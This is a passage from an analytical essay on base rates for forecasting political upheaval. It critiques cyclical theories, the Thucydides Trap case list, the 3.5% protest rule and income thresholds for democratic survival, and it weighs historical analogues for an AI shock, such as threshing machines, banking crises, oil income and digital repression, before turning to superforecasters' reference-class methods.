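A fourth peak in 2020 would make the cycle much more credible. If peaks were random, the chance that the second and third gaps would both fall within 20% of the first is only about 1.2%, and the chance that this would happen in at least one of ten series is about 11%. The unrest of the 2010s doesn't settle whether the fourth peak occurred, because it was mostly peaceful protest rather than violence.

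Yearly counts of violence fluctuate, so researchers often plot a moving average, but this smoothing can also create waves that aren't in the data. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect, after the economist Eugen Slutsky and the statistician Udny Yule, who worked on it in the 1920s. Slutsky added up lottery numbers in overlapping groups of ten and got a curve that closely resembled the British business cycle.

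In an 11-year moving average of pure noise, for example, the averages for two neighboring years share ten of their eleven yearly figures, so their correlation is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the yearly figures themselves are unrelated. One very violent year raises eleven averages in a row, and a few violent years that happen to fall close together produce a broad hump. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the raw figures rise from below their long-run level to above it about once every 4 years, and the smoothed figures do so about once every 15.

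Over the 230 years of Turchin's data, that would make about 16 humps. A historian who picked the three or four tallest would find gaps of roughly 50 years between them, even though nothing caused that spacing. The American outbreaks were real, but smoothing could still make unrelated outbreaks look like parts of one wave.

A simple way to test a claimed cycle is to generate many artificial series with no cycle, smooth them in the same way as the real series, and see how often they look as regular. The artificial series should have the same tendency as the real one for bad years to follow bad years. Shuffling the real years destroys that tendency, which makes the test too easy to pass.

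### Missing records in the Seshat database

The retracted study from Turchin's circle was about religion, but its mistake could affect any count of past crises. Using Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped build, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that gods who punish immoral behavior appear only after a society has grown to about a million people. Keio University announced in *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019) that such beliefs were a consequence of large societies, not a cause.

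Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues showed in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that Seshat had no information on moralizing gods for 490 of the 801 observations (61%), which were labeled "unknown". The original paper's analysis code changed all 490 to "absent" before running the tests, and the paper didn't mention this in its description of the methods.

The change mattered because the gaps weren't random. Historians mostly learn about beliefs from writing, and small societies seldom wrote. Treating missing records as evidence of absence therefore made small societies look as if they had no moralizing gods. In Hawaii, the data dated the first appearance of such gods to the arrival of Europeans, who wrote the local beliefs down. The main test covered twelve regions. In only one did the data contain a known absence of moralizing gods before their first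 appearance, and other historians dispute that case.

Beheim and colleagues then moved each first appearance back by a single century, the smallest step the data allow. This reversed the result, putting moralizing gods before the steepest growth in social complexity. They also fitted a model only to the known cases and estimated that these gods arrived, on average, about 960 years before the first record of them.

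Whitehouse's team defended the coding by arguing that direct evidence of the beliefs was what mattered. A further reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, argued that the critics had mishandled gods who arrived by conquest or spread from societies that were already complex, and that the original finding held once this was fixed. But the critics had run the test on only the six regions where the gods didn't arrive by conquest or mission, and got much the same result as for all twelve. Retraction Watch reported that Whitehouse's team withdrew the original paper in July 2021, after its own reanalysis weakened the conclusions. A revised version came out in another journal in 2022.

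Six of the critics declared that they worked on a competing database. But anyone can check the 490 recoded values because Whitehouse and colleagues had published their data and code, unlike many people who make claims about historical cycles.

The same mistake is easy to make when counting crises. Suppose a database covers 100 centuries in large states and 100 in small states. For large states, it records crises in 30 centuries. For small states, it records crises in 15 centuries and calm in 35, and has no evidence for the other 50. If the researchers code those 50 as calm, small states have a crisis rate of 15%, half the rate for large states. If they leave them out, the rate is 30% for both. If all 50 had crises, the rate for small states is 65%. A forecaster should calculate all three rates and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

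Modern records have gaps too. Where the government controls the press, the army can keep a mutiny out of the news and therefore out of a dataset, which can make the most secretive dictatorships seem the most stable.

### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

One possible base rate for the chance that rivalry over AI will end in war between the United States and China comes from the political scientist Graham Allison's "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' rise. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Hanania (2021) notes that a naive reading of this count gives a 75% chance of an American war with China in the coming decades.

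Even if everyone accepted the list, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 16 would run from about 48% to 93%. The 75% chance of war also applies to a whole rivalry, however long it lasts. If the risk is constant, that works out to 24% per decade for a 50-year rivalry and 37% per decade for a 30-year one.

The list itself is harder to defend. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania objects to unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. Selection bias is a particular danger here because war makes a rivalry memorable. When one country overtakes another without much conflict, historians may never describe the two as rivals, and the case may be left off the list. Adding five missing peaceful cases would lower the rate of war from 75% to 57%, and adding fifteen would lower it to 39%.

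An attempt to repeat the study shows how loose the selection is. Students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science used the same research question, method and literature as Allison's project, but found 21 cases. They then dropped three that they judged to be mainly about religion or dynasties, leaving 18. Dropping them may be sensible for a comparison with modern China, but it is another choice made by people who already knew how each case ended. All three involved France, which suggests that such a list contains fewer independent cases than it appears to.

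Allison acknowledges part of the problem in an appendix to his book, which responds to the objection that the case file is too small for statistics, though under the heading "Seven Straw Men". The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes the project as still assembling its measures of national power. Without fixed measures, an outsider can't check whether a given pair of countries belongs on the list.

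A researcher could get a better count by selecting cases with a mechanical rule, such as every pair of neighboring or rival great powers in which one economy overtook the other, and only then checking which pairs went to war. The researcher would still have to define "great power", but could do so without looking at the outcomes. Until such a list exists, 12 out of 16 is a reason to take the danger seriously but a poor estimate of how likely war is.

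### The 3.5% rule for protest movements

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, chose cases far more carefully. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a dataset of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, and it counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. By this standard, India's independence movement was only a partial success. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

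In 2013 Chenoweth added that no government had withstood a campaign that mobilized 3.5% of the population at its peak. The claim spread widely. Robson (2019) wrote in a BBC article, *The '3.5% rule'*, that protests of this size had never failed to bring about change.

That "never" describes the campaigns that passed 3.5%, and there were at most ten of them. *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, a critical essay in the activist magazine Convergence, reports that the eleventh largest campaign in the dataset, the Palestinian uprising in 1990, mobilized 3.45% of the population and failed.

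Ten successes out of ten suggest that a campaign's size matters. If large campaigns succeeded only 55% of the time, like nonviolent campaigns in general, the probability of ten successes in a row would be about 0.25%. But the record cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in four, because even at 26% there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in ten campaigns. Several of the successes, including those in Czechoslovakia and Albania, also came as communist rule was collapsing across eastern Europe, so their outcomes were hardly independent.

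The cutoff is also only slightly above the turnout of a failed campaign. Convergence points out that the rule, taken literally, implies that the Palestinians would have ended the Israeli occupation if they had mobilized 152,000 people instead of 150,000. Many of the turnout figures are rough estimates, so a small revision could put a failed campaign above the cutoff.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) reports that Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively after mobilizing more than 6% of the population, and now calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law". Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. Reaching 3.5% isn't necessary for success either, since most of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded never did. High turnout may also not be much of a cause of success. Chenoweth notes that organization and momentum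 often come before a huge turnout, and people are more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

The more serious problem for forecasters is that the success rate of civil resistance as a whole has dropped, from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010. Anyone who used the 1990s rate twenty years later would have overestimated the chance of success. The Task Force model also lost accuracy after its best decade.

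Chenoweth attributes the fall in the success rate partly to autocrats learning from the same history as their opponents. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and brought in foreigners, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. Protest organizers also rely more on street demonstrations alone, which are easier to arrange online than strikes but put less pressure on a government. If this explanation is right, the fall is more than chance, and the success rate won't return to its earlier level by itself.

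People have nevertheless applied the rule to the United States, where 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million. The "No Kings" protests of 2025 drew close to 2%. But the dataset covers campaigns to remove a government by means outside the normal political process, and most American protests have had narrower aims. For a campaign that does fit that description, a forecaster would do better to start from the recent success rate of about a third and raise it for an unusually large turnout than to start from 100% and lower it.

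### Income and age limits for democracies

In 1997, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever failed in a country with an income above $6,055 per person. Like the 3.5% rule, this reassuring pattern rests on a threshold. The $6,055 figure was Argentina's income per person in 1975, the year before a military coup there.

Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* converts this threshold to $35,966 in 2025 money. The only backsliding democracies above it are the United States, at $89,678, and South Korea, at $37,675. South Korea has so far fought off the threat to its democracy. Hungary, the richest backsliding democracy to have become authoritarian, was below the threshold at $25,703.

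That conversion treats the $6,055 as 1975 dollars. The figure is for Argentina in 1975, but Przeworski and Limongi most likely expressed it in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. If so, the threshold is worth about $18,000 today, and Hungary was above it. In the 2011 dollars that Treisman uses, the threshold is roughly $12,700, and every dataset in Treisman's draft contains a richer democracy that failed. Even if the figure were in 1975 dollars, as Kaufman reads it, the threshold would be about $25,000 in 2011 dollars, slightly below Hungary's income when its democracy failed.

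Treisman's more recent limits, about $26,000 per person and 52 years, follow the same idea. The table shows the case that set each record. It leaves out foreign occupations and Polity's disputed downgrade of the United States.

| Dataset | Richest case of breakdown | Longest-lived case of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years |
| V-Dem, all democracies | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years |
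| V-Dem, loss of liberal democracy | Poland 2016, $25,000 | Portugal 2020, 44 years |
| Freedom House | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | n/a |
| Lexical Index | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years |

Every income record dates from 2014 or later, close to the end of the data. Anyone who had set the threshold in 2010 would have set it lower, and a country would have crossed it within a few years.

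The United States broke two of these records in 2025, when it lost its V-Dem status as a liberal democracy after more than 50 years and at over twice Poland's income. The limits of $26,000 and 52 years are unaffected because they apply to losing democracy altogether, which is a larger event. But a forecaster who had treated $25,000 and 44 years as safe limits for liberal democracy would have been wrong about both within five years of Treisman's draft.

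Records like these tend to be beaten as cases accumulate. Suppose a dataset contains 100 breakdowns, and the democracies that break down are getting neither richer nor poorer over time. The chance that one of the next 20 breakdowns sets a new income record is then 20/120, or about 17%. At V-Dem's recent pace of about two breakdowns a year, those 20 would take a decade. The real chance is probably higher, because the world is getting richer and more democracies now have incomes high enough to set a record.

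A researcher who chooses a cutoff after seeing the data can always place it above every failure. If 20 of 100 democracies fail at random, regardless of income, about four of the survivors will, on average, be richer than the richest failure. The researcher could truthfully report that no democracy above that income had ever failed, and could find a similar cutoff for rainfall or the length of the country's name. The test is how many cases lie above the cutoff. If 30 of the 100 democracies did, luck would be a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce a group that large with no failures less than once in a thousand tries.

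Counting years can easily overstate that number. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* looks at democracies more than 50 years old and finds 1,076 country-years without a failure. If each year is treated as a separate trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a risk of about 0.1% a year. But the years come from only 25 countries, and with 25 trials the same formula gives 3.7%.

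Neither extreme is believable, because the years aren't independent, but a democracy that lasts another 50 years has passed more than one test. Skeptonomics estimates the risk at 0.2% to 1% a year, or about 2% to 10% over a decade. Przeworski put the chance that an American party would refuse to accept an election result at 1 in 1.8 million, but a record of a few dozen old democracies can't support a number that small. Even the count of zero failures depends on the dataset, since Treisman's records include Venezuela failing at 51 years and Greece at 52.

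Most of the case for the income finding does not depend on the cutoff. Treisman's survival models contain no threshold, and in all four datasets the risk of breakdown falls gradually as income rises. In Polity's data, 73% of breakdowns were in countries with incomes under $10,000 that had been democratic for less than 20 years, compared with 65% in V-Dem's data. Those shares prove little by themselves, because many democracies have been young and poor, but wealth is still associated with survival in the models, which account for this.

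The pattern also has a plausible explanation. Kaufman argues that rival groups in a rich country do better to compete for a larger share of the wealth under democratic rules than to risk losses by trying to seize it all. Rich countries also tend to have larger middle classes and more varied private sectors, so a would-be autocrat has more people to subdue. Kaufman admits that the causal links remain unclear and may not hold in future, but thinks that wealth greatly improves the odds that American democracy will survive.

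When Treisman adds inequality, oil income and state capacity to the models, the effect of income is no longer statistically significant in any dataset. This is probably because rich countries nearly always have capable governments. The correlation between income and state capacity is 0.86, so the data can't show which of them protects a country. That uncertainty hardly matters for a forecast about a country that has both, but it matters a good deal if the country has become rich without becoming well governed.

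The other weak point is Latin America, where an earlier study found no link between income and democratic survival. Treisman shows that a link appears once Argentina and Uruguay are left out. But they are the region's best-known examples of fairly prosperous democracies that fell to dictators, and Argentina set the original $6,055 record, so leaving them out was bound to make wealth look more protective. Treisman's explanation, that the two countries had an unusual kind of military regime, may be correct, but it came after the result.

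The evidence for the global relationship between income and democratic survival comes from many more than two countries, so forecasters have good reason to keep income in their models as a gradual effect and to drop the claim that democracies never fail above a certain income. If a democracy with an income of $60,000 a head failed, that failure would disprove the claim but would probably change the estimated effect of income only a little, because the estimate from the Polity data uses more than 3,600 country-years. It would mainly discredit the model's tiny risk estimates for the richest countries.

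## Past shocks that resemble the arrival of AI

Survival models estimate gradual effects, such as the extra safety that comes with each doubling of income. They are little help with a year in which a tenth of a country's office workers lose their jobs to software. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive as a shock, meaning a large and fairly sudden change that starts outside politics, needs a different question. Instead of asking how often regimes fall, the forecaster asks how often they fall after a shock of this kind. The answer is a conditional base rate, and it enters the forecast like this:

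P(upheaval) = P(shock) × P(upheaval | shock) + P(no shock) × P(upheaval | no shock)

The vertical bar means "given". The updated estimate from Treisman's model is a 2.5% risk that American democracy breaks down within a decade. If a large AI shock has a 40% chance of arriving in that time and would double the risk to 5%, the forecast is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2.5%, or 3.5%. The first product, 2%, is the chance of a shock followed by a breakdown. Half of that would have happened anyway, so the possibility of a shock adds only one percentage point to the forecast.

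Forecasters have no completed AI cases to count, so they have to use older shocks to estimate the probability of upheaval given a shock. The best candidates are financial crises, oil income, digital surveillance and the mechanization of farm work.

### Counting the shocks that came to nothing

The forecast needs the chance that a democracy will collapse given an economic crisis. Famous collapses are a poor starting point for estimating this. Many of them have an economic crisis behind them, but looking back for causes only gives the chance of a crisis given a collapse.

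In a hypothetical world, 50 democracies have a banking crisis and 5 of them fail, while 100 have no crisis and 5 of those fail. Half of the failures follow a crisis, but 90% of the democracies that have a crisis survive. The useful figures are the failure rates, 10% with a crisis and 5% without, which give a multiplier of 2. Calculating these rates requires the uneventful cases that Turchin's list of crises mostly leaves out.

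### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Swing riots began among farm workers in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. They became the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials. They were named after "Captain Swing", an invented figure whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. One grievance was the threshing machine, which separates grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income, and the machines let one worker do the work of five or ten.

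*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines by 1830. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

Comparing parishes with and without threshing machines could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and, in 1830, fewer riots, although clay had made no difference to unrest in earlier decades. Riots can't change the soil, so this is good evidence that the machines caused some of the unrest.

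The number of riots the machines caused is far less certain. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots per machine. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which implies about 0.4 machine-caused riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31 riots of all kinds. The simpler comparison gives about 0.35 extra riots per machine, enough to explain only 7% of the total. Poor records account for some of the gap, since newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked machines.

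The effect also depended on whether workers had other ways to make a living. It was only a third as large in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, and it was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller samples. The comparisons are relevant to AI because an accountant replaced by software can move to another job by retraining, unless AI becomes able to do that job at about the same time.

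Caprettini and Voth also list reasons why later automation caused so little violence. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, and threshing machines created no new skilled jobs. More recent machines displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, and did so fairly slowly. They also often raised the demand for skilled labor. AI could turn out more like the threshing machine, displacing a large group of workers without creating new skilled jobs.

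The study covers thousands of parishes but only one regime, which survived. The army put down the riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and a period of institutional reform followed. A forecaster can use the study for questions about unrest, but not to estimate how often regimes collapse.

Farm laborers in 1830 also couldn't vote, unlike their modern counterparts. Research on industrial robots has mostly found effects on voting. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in American labor markets with more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if robot use had stopped growing in the years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result. The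 finding is evidence about who wins elections, which is a separate question from whether elections continue.

### Financial crises and the far right

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) provides the kind of list needed to calculate a conditional rate. It covers 827 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, and 103 banking crises. Most of the crises did not end in political disaster.

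Far-right parties averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after it. After controlling for growth and inflation, Funke and colleagues find that the far-right share rose by about 30%, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left made no comparable gains. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary by the same researchers, reports that after crises demonstrations almost tripled, riots doubled and general strikes rose by at least a third.

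People worry about these figures because of the 1930s. The Nazis won 18.3% of the German vote in 1930, over 30% in both elections of 1932 and over 40% in March 1933. But far-right parties also made gains in Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, and none of those countries became a dictatorship through elections or civil conflict. Funke and colleagues note that Germany and Italy account for part of the average increase between the wars, and their estimate for that period alone is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The increase since the Second World War is smaller, at 3.8 percentage points, but it is more widespread and has much stronger statistical support.

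Funke and colleagues' notes on missing elections allow a rough count of how often democracy ended, though their study wasn't designed to measure this. Leaving aside foreign occupation, dictatorships interrupted free elections in Italy, Portugal, Germany, Austria, Spain and, twice, Greece. That makes seven endings for 103 banking crises, or about 7%. This rate is too high in that it counts every ending as the result of a banking crisis, including the Greek colonels' coup of 1967, but too low in that some of the crises hit monarchies that had no democracy to lose. Six of the seven endings fell between 1924 and 1937, so they are hardly independent, and none of the 20 countries suffered one after the crisis of 2008.

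The most interesting result for AI is that ordinary recessions had little or no political effect. Even severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person shrank by an average of 5.8% a year, had much smaller effects than financial crises. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters forgive a downturn caused by a war or an oil price shock, but see a banking crisis as the result of favoritism and policy failure, and resent paying to rescue the banks.

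If that explanation is right, the political effect of AI job losses will depend a good deal on whom people blame. If they blame a few very rich companies and a government that protected them, the effect would resemble that of a banking crisis more than that of a recession. But the explanation is a conjecture that the data don't test. A collapse in AI share prices would be a closer match to the crises Funke and colleagues studied, but only if it brought down banks, since they exclude crashes confined to the stock market.

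Another difference is that most of the political effects of a financial crisis fade within ten years, presumably because banks recover and people find work. But jobs automated by software usually don't come back. A forecaster who applies the rate of decline found in this research to AI may therefore underestimate its political effects in later years.

### Oil income and autocratic survival

Some people expect AI to let governments fund themselves without their citizens' work or taxes. The closest precedent is oil. Research on oil-funded governments is about how they become entrenched rather than about unrest.

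Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, distinguished dictatorships that are replaced by a rival autocratic group from those that give way to democracy. They compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Ghana couldn't produce the result. When oil income rose, dictatorships became less likely to fall to rival autocrats, but no less likely to become democracies. They also linked oil income to higher military spending, which may discourage officers from attempting a coup.

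The wording of a question can determine how much AI changes the forecast. If income from AI affects politics the way income from oil does, it should raise the probability of a yes to "Will the same regime still be in power in 2036?" but hardly change the probability of a yes to "Will the country be a democracy in 2036?"

Other researchers doubt that there is a general pattern. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They argue that researchers have mistaken a particular series of events in the Middle East and North Africa for a general law about oil. If so, the hundreds of country-years from the region are closer to one case than to hundreds of independent ones.

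The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Smith and Waldner mainly dispute the claim that oil prevents democracy, and Wright and colleagues also found that it doesn't. The narrower claim, that oil money protects a dictator from other would-be dictators, is better supported, although the problems of measurement and case selection that Smith and Waldner describe could affect it too.

An important weakness of the analogy is that governments usually control the oil in their territory, whereas AI income goes first to the companies that own the models and chips. Few countries have many such companies. For most dictatorships, AI could be another import to pay for, and it might shrink the tax base by putting taxpayers out of work. The oil research therefore fits a state that owns a leading AI industry much better than one that buys AI from abroad.

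### Digital repression and facial recognition

Surveillance is the only one of these precedents in which researchers have studied an early form of AI itself. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. At that ratio, a country of 1.4 billion would need over 23 million employees and informants. Software appeals to dictators because it could do much of their work for a fraction of the cost.

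Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, asked whether dictatorships that used more digital repression between 2001 and 2017 had fewer protests and lasted longer. They measured digital repression by combining six expert ratings into one index, covering practices such as filtering the internet, monitoring social media and shutting down networks.

In any given year, 58% of dictatorships faced at least one protest. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a typical difference between cases, lowered that share by 4 to 6 percentage points. Torture and political killings rose at the same time, so the new tools seem to have helped governments choose targets for violence rather than replace it.

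The results for regime survival are mixed. Dictatorships collapsed at a rate of 3.7% a year, and those that scored one unit higher on digital repression had collapse rates about 1.3 percentage points lower. Over a decade, that difference would reduce the chance of collapse from about 31% to about 22%. But when Frantz and colleagues examined changes within individual regimes, the effect of increasing digital repression was close to zero. The difference between regimes also lost statistical significance under other standard methods.

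A rough calculation suggests that the smaller estimate is closer to the truth, at least for the tools of that period. Protests toppled 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If digital repression removes about 9% of protests, and those protests are as dangerous to the regime as the rest, it prevents about 2% of collapses. That lowers the yearly rate by less than 0.1 points, far less than 1.3. The larger estimate may arise because regimes such as China's and Saudi Arabia's used digital repression heavily and were also strong for other reasons.

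The calculation could underestimate the dictators' chances of staying in power if digital tools mainly stop the most dangerous protests. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) argues that these tools work largely by keeping opposition groups from growing. Protest datasets omit movements that never formed, including any that might have brought down a government.

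Facial recognition is closer to modern AI than an internet shutdown is. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches reports of local unrest in China with contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial recognition. Officials bought more of it after unrest, so simply comparing places that had more with places that had less would be misleading. The paper instead uses the weather, which can make protest easier or more tempting and which officials can't control. If facial recognition helps prevent unrest, weather that favors protest should lead to less unrest where the police already have more of the technology.

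In places with an average amount of facial recognition technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of facial recognition reduced that effect by about 0.23, or a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests the result isn't just about richer or more modern places. The statistical evidence for the main estimate is rather weak, but it is stronger when the model accounts for population.

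Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is early but direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people repression depends on.

These findings concern local unrest in one country, China, whose regime was not close to falling. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI, though they add "(yet)". The study supports a lower forecast for protest in a well-equipped dictatorship. Extending that conclusion to regime survival requires a further assumption, for which the evidence from Frantz and colleagues gives only limited support.

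### From protests and votes to the fall of a regime

Few of the results concern regimes, which is easier to see when they are all in the same units. Each ratio below is the outcome with the shock divided by the outcome without it.

| Past shock | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Parish has a riot | 1.9 |
| Financial crisis | Far-right share of the vote | 1.3 |
| Financial crisis | Number of street protests | More than 2 |
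| Facial recognition in China | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest | 0.75 |
| More digital repression | Dictatorship has a protest that year | About 0.9 |
| More digital repression, comparing regimes | Dictatorship collapses that year | 0.65 |
| More digital repression, within one regime | Dictatorship collapses that year | About 1 |

A forecaster can't take the 2 for protests and double the risk of regime collapse, because most regimes that fall do so in other ways. Suppose protests cause a share *s* of all collapses, and a shock multiplies the number of protests by *m* without changing how dangerous each one is. The risk of collapse is then multiplied by

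1 + *s*(*m* − 1)

For dictatorships, *s* is about 0.23, so doubling the protests raises the risk by 23%, from 3.7% a year to about 4.6%. If the shock has a 40% chance of happening, the forecast rises only to about 4.0%. The true share may be higher, since elections ended as many dictatorships as protests did and often took place during mass protests. Counting elections as well would give a multiplier of about 1.5.

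The formula is less useful for democracies, which mostly end through coups or at the hands of elected leaders. Protest can still matter, as it did in Madagascar. But an economic shock is more likely to end a democracy through an election. For that to happen, a voter backlash has to bring in a leader who wants to dismantle democracy, and the leader then has to succeed.

Each step needs its own estimate. To use invented numbers, if a shock raised the chance of electing such a leader from 10% to 15%, and one in five of these leaders succeeded, the risk of breakdown would rise from 2% to 3%. The research on financial crises helps estimate the chance of election, but a 30% larger vote share may or may not change who governs, depending on how close the party already was to power. To estimate the leader's chance of success, a forecaster has to go back to the records of declining democracies, despite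 their problems.

AI may also bring several of these shocks at once, and they won't all change the risk of upheaval in the same direction. In a dictatorship, lost jobs would give people more reason to protest, while surveillance would make protest harder. No past case in this research combines a large labor shock with cheap, capable surveillance, so multiplying the separate ratios would give a precise-looking estimate of a combined effect that nobody has studied.

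### The labor shock so far

Evidence from 2025 suggested that AI had hurt one part of the US labor market but not the whole. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from payroll records that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the labor market since the release of ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Under Turchin's theory, however, frustration among people like them is dangerous.

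Political attitudes have moved faster than employment. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites polls in which 26% of American voters felt positive about AI and 46% negative, and only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025. Yet at the time of the essay, AI didn't appear in Gallup's regular poll on the country's most important problems.

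McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, partly because of lost jobs. That may well happen, but the case for it rests on the speed of AI progress and warnings from executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, not on a count of people who have already lost work. The polls don't show that job losses caused the hostility to AI, which McGuire also links to concerns about safety, privacy and surveillance. The polls are evidence of a change in opinion, which comes before the changes in voting that Funke and colleagues measured and well before anything that threatens a regime.

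However, a forecaster shouldn't wait for mass unemployment before taking the labor shock seriously. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in English parishes where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The national average would have hidden most of this gap. Researchers could now check whether votes and protests have started to diverge between districts where many people do work that AI can do and otherwise similar districts.

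## How skilled forecasters choose and weight reference classes

Democracy datasets, survival models and past shocks give different rates for much the same event. For the end of a democracy within ten years, V-Dem's count since 2000 gives about 20%, and the record of rich countries after banking crises gives about 7%. Treisman's model, updated for the recent American decline, gives 2.5% for the United States. Superforecasters often have to reconcile rates that differ like this, and they have a routine for it that anyone can copy.

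### A routine for choosing classes

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the training that the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers. Trainers told them to consider several reference classes before looking at details specific to the event, and to average the estimates when more than one was available from polls, models or experts.

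Suppose the question is whether the United States will have a coup next year. The forecaster starts by listing a few simple reference classes, such as all countries, all democracies, rich democracies and presidential democracies, then looks up the coup rate for each and the number of cases behind it. The forecaster blends these rates into one starting figure and only then considers American politics, moving the figure a little for each detail that matters. The order is important, as Seymour Fox's hopeful guess about the Israeli textbook showed.

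Skilled forecasters start with simple reference classes because these are harder to steer toward a preferred answer. Jacob Steinhardt's course notes, *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, discuss a 2016 article about Donald Trump that counted only candidates who "could never be president", which excluded anyone who had won. The article raised the resulting base rate of 0% to 3% because Trump was polling well, but the base rate only repeated the writer's opinion of him. A class such as "candidates leading their party's polls" would have included winners and losers. Forecasters of political upheaval make the same mistake if they count only "democracies with strong institutions" and judge the strength of the institutions by whether they survived.

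It can help to split an event into its possible causes and find a reference class for each. Steinhardt does this to estimate whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. He assigns 2% to resignation, impeachment or the end of the presidency itself, 3.5% to assassination and 10.5% to natural death, which leaves an 84% chance that Biden stays. The split allows for Biden's age and wealth, but the estimate also rests on four past assassinations and several arbitrary choices. For the breakdown of a democracy, the natural split is between coups and incumbent takeovers.

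Final adjustments to the base rate should be small and specific. If public quarrels between a president and the generals are twice as common before coups as in other years, such a quarrel justifies doubling the odds of a coup, but not raising the probability from 1% to 20%. Mellers and colleagues report that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioral predictor of accuracy, although this may be because keen forecasters did more of everything. Superforecasters' fine distinctions also carried information, since their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%. This rounding would turn both a 0.3% and a 3% risk of a coup into zero.

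### Narrow classes and broad ones

In an online discussion of American coup risk, one participant put the base rate at about 0.3% for rich, long-lived democracies and about 3% for presidential democracies. They gave no dataset or time period, so the numbers are only an illustration. If these are yearly rates, the risk over ten years would be about 3% using the first and 26% using the second.

The United States belongs to both classes, but the participant saw that neither fits it well. Most of the other old democracies, such as Britain, Sweden and New Zealand, have parliamentary systems. The democracies most like the American one had coups long ago. A class of rich, old, presidential democracies would fit better, but the United States is almost its only member.

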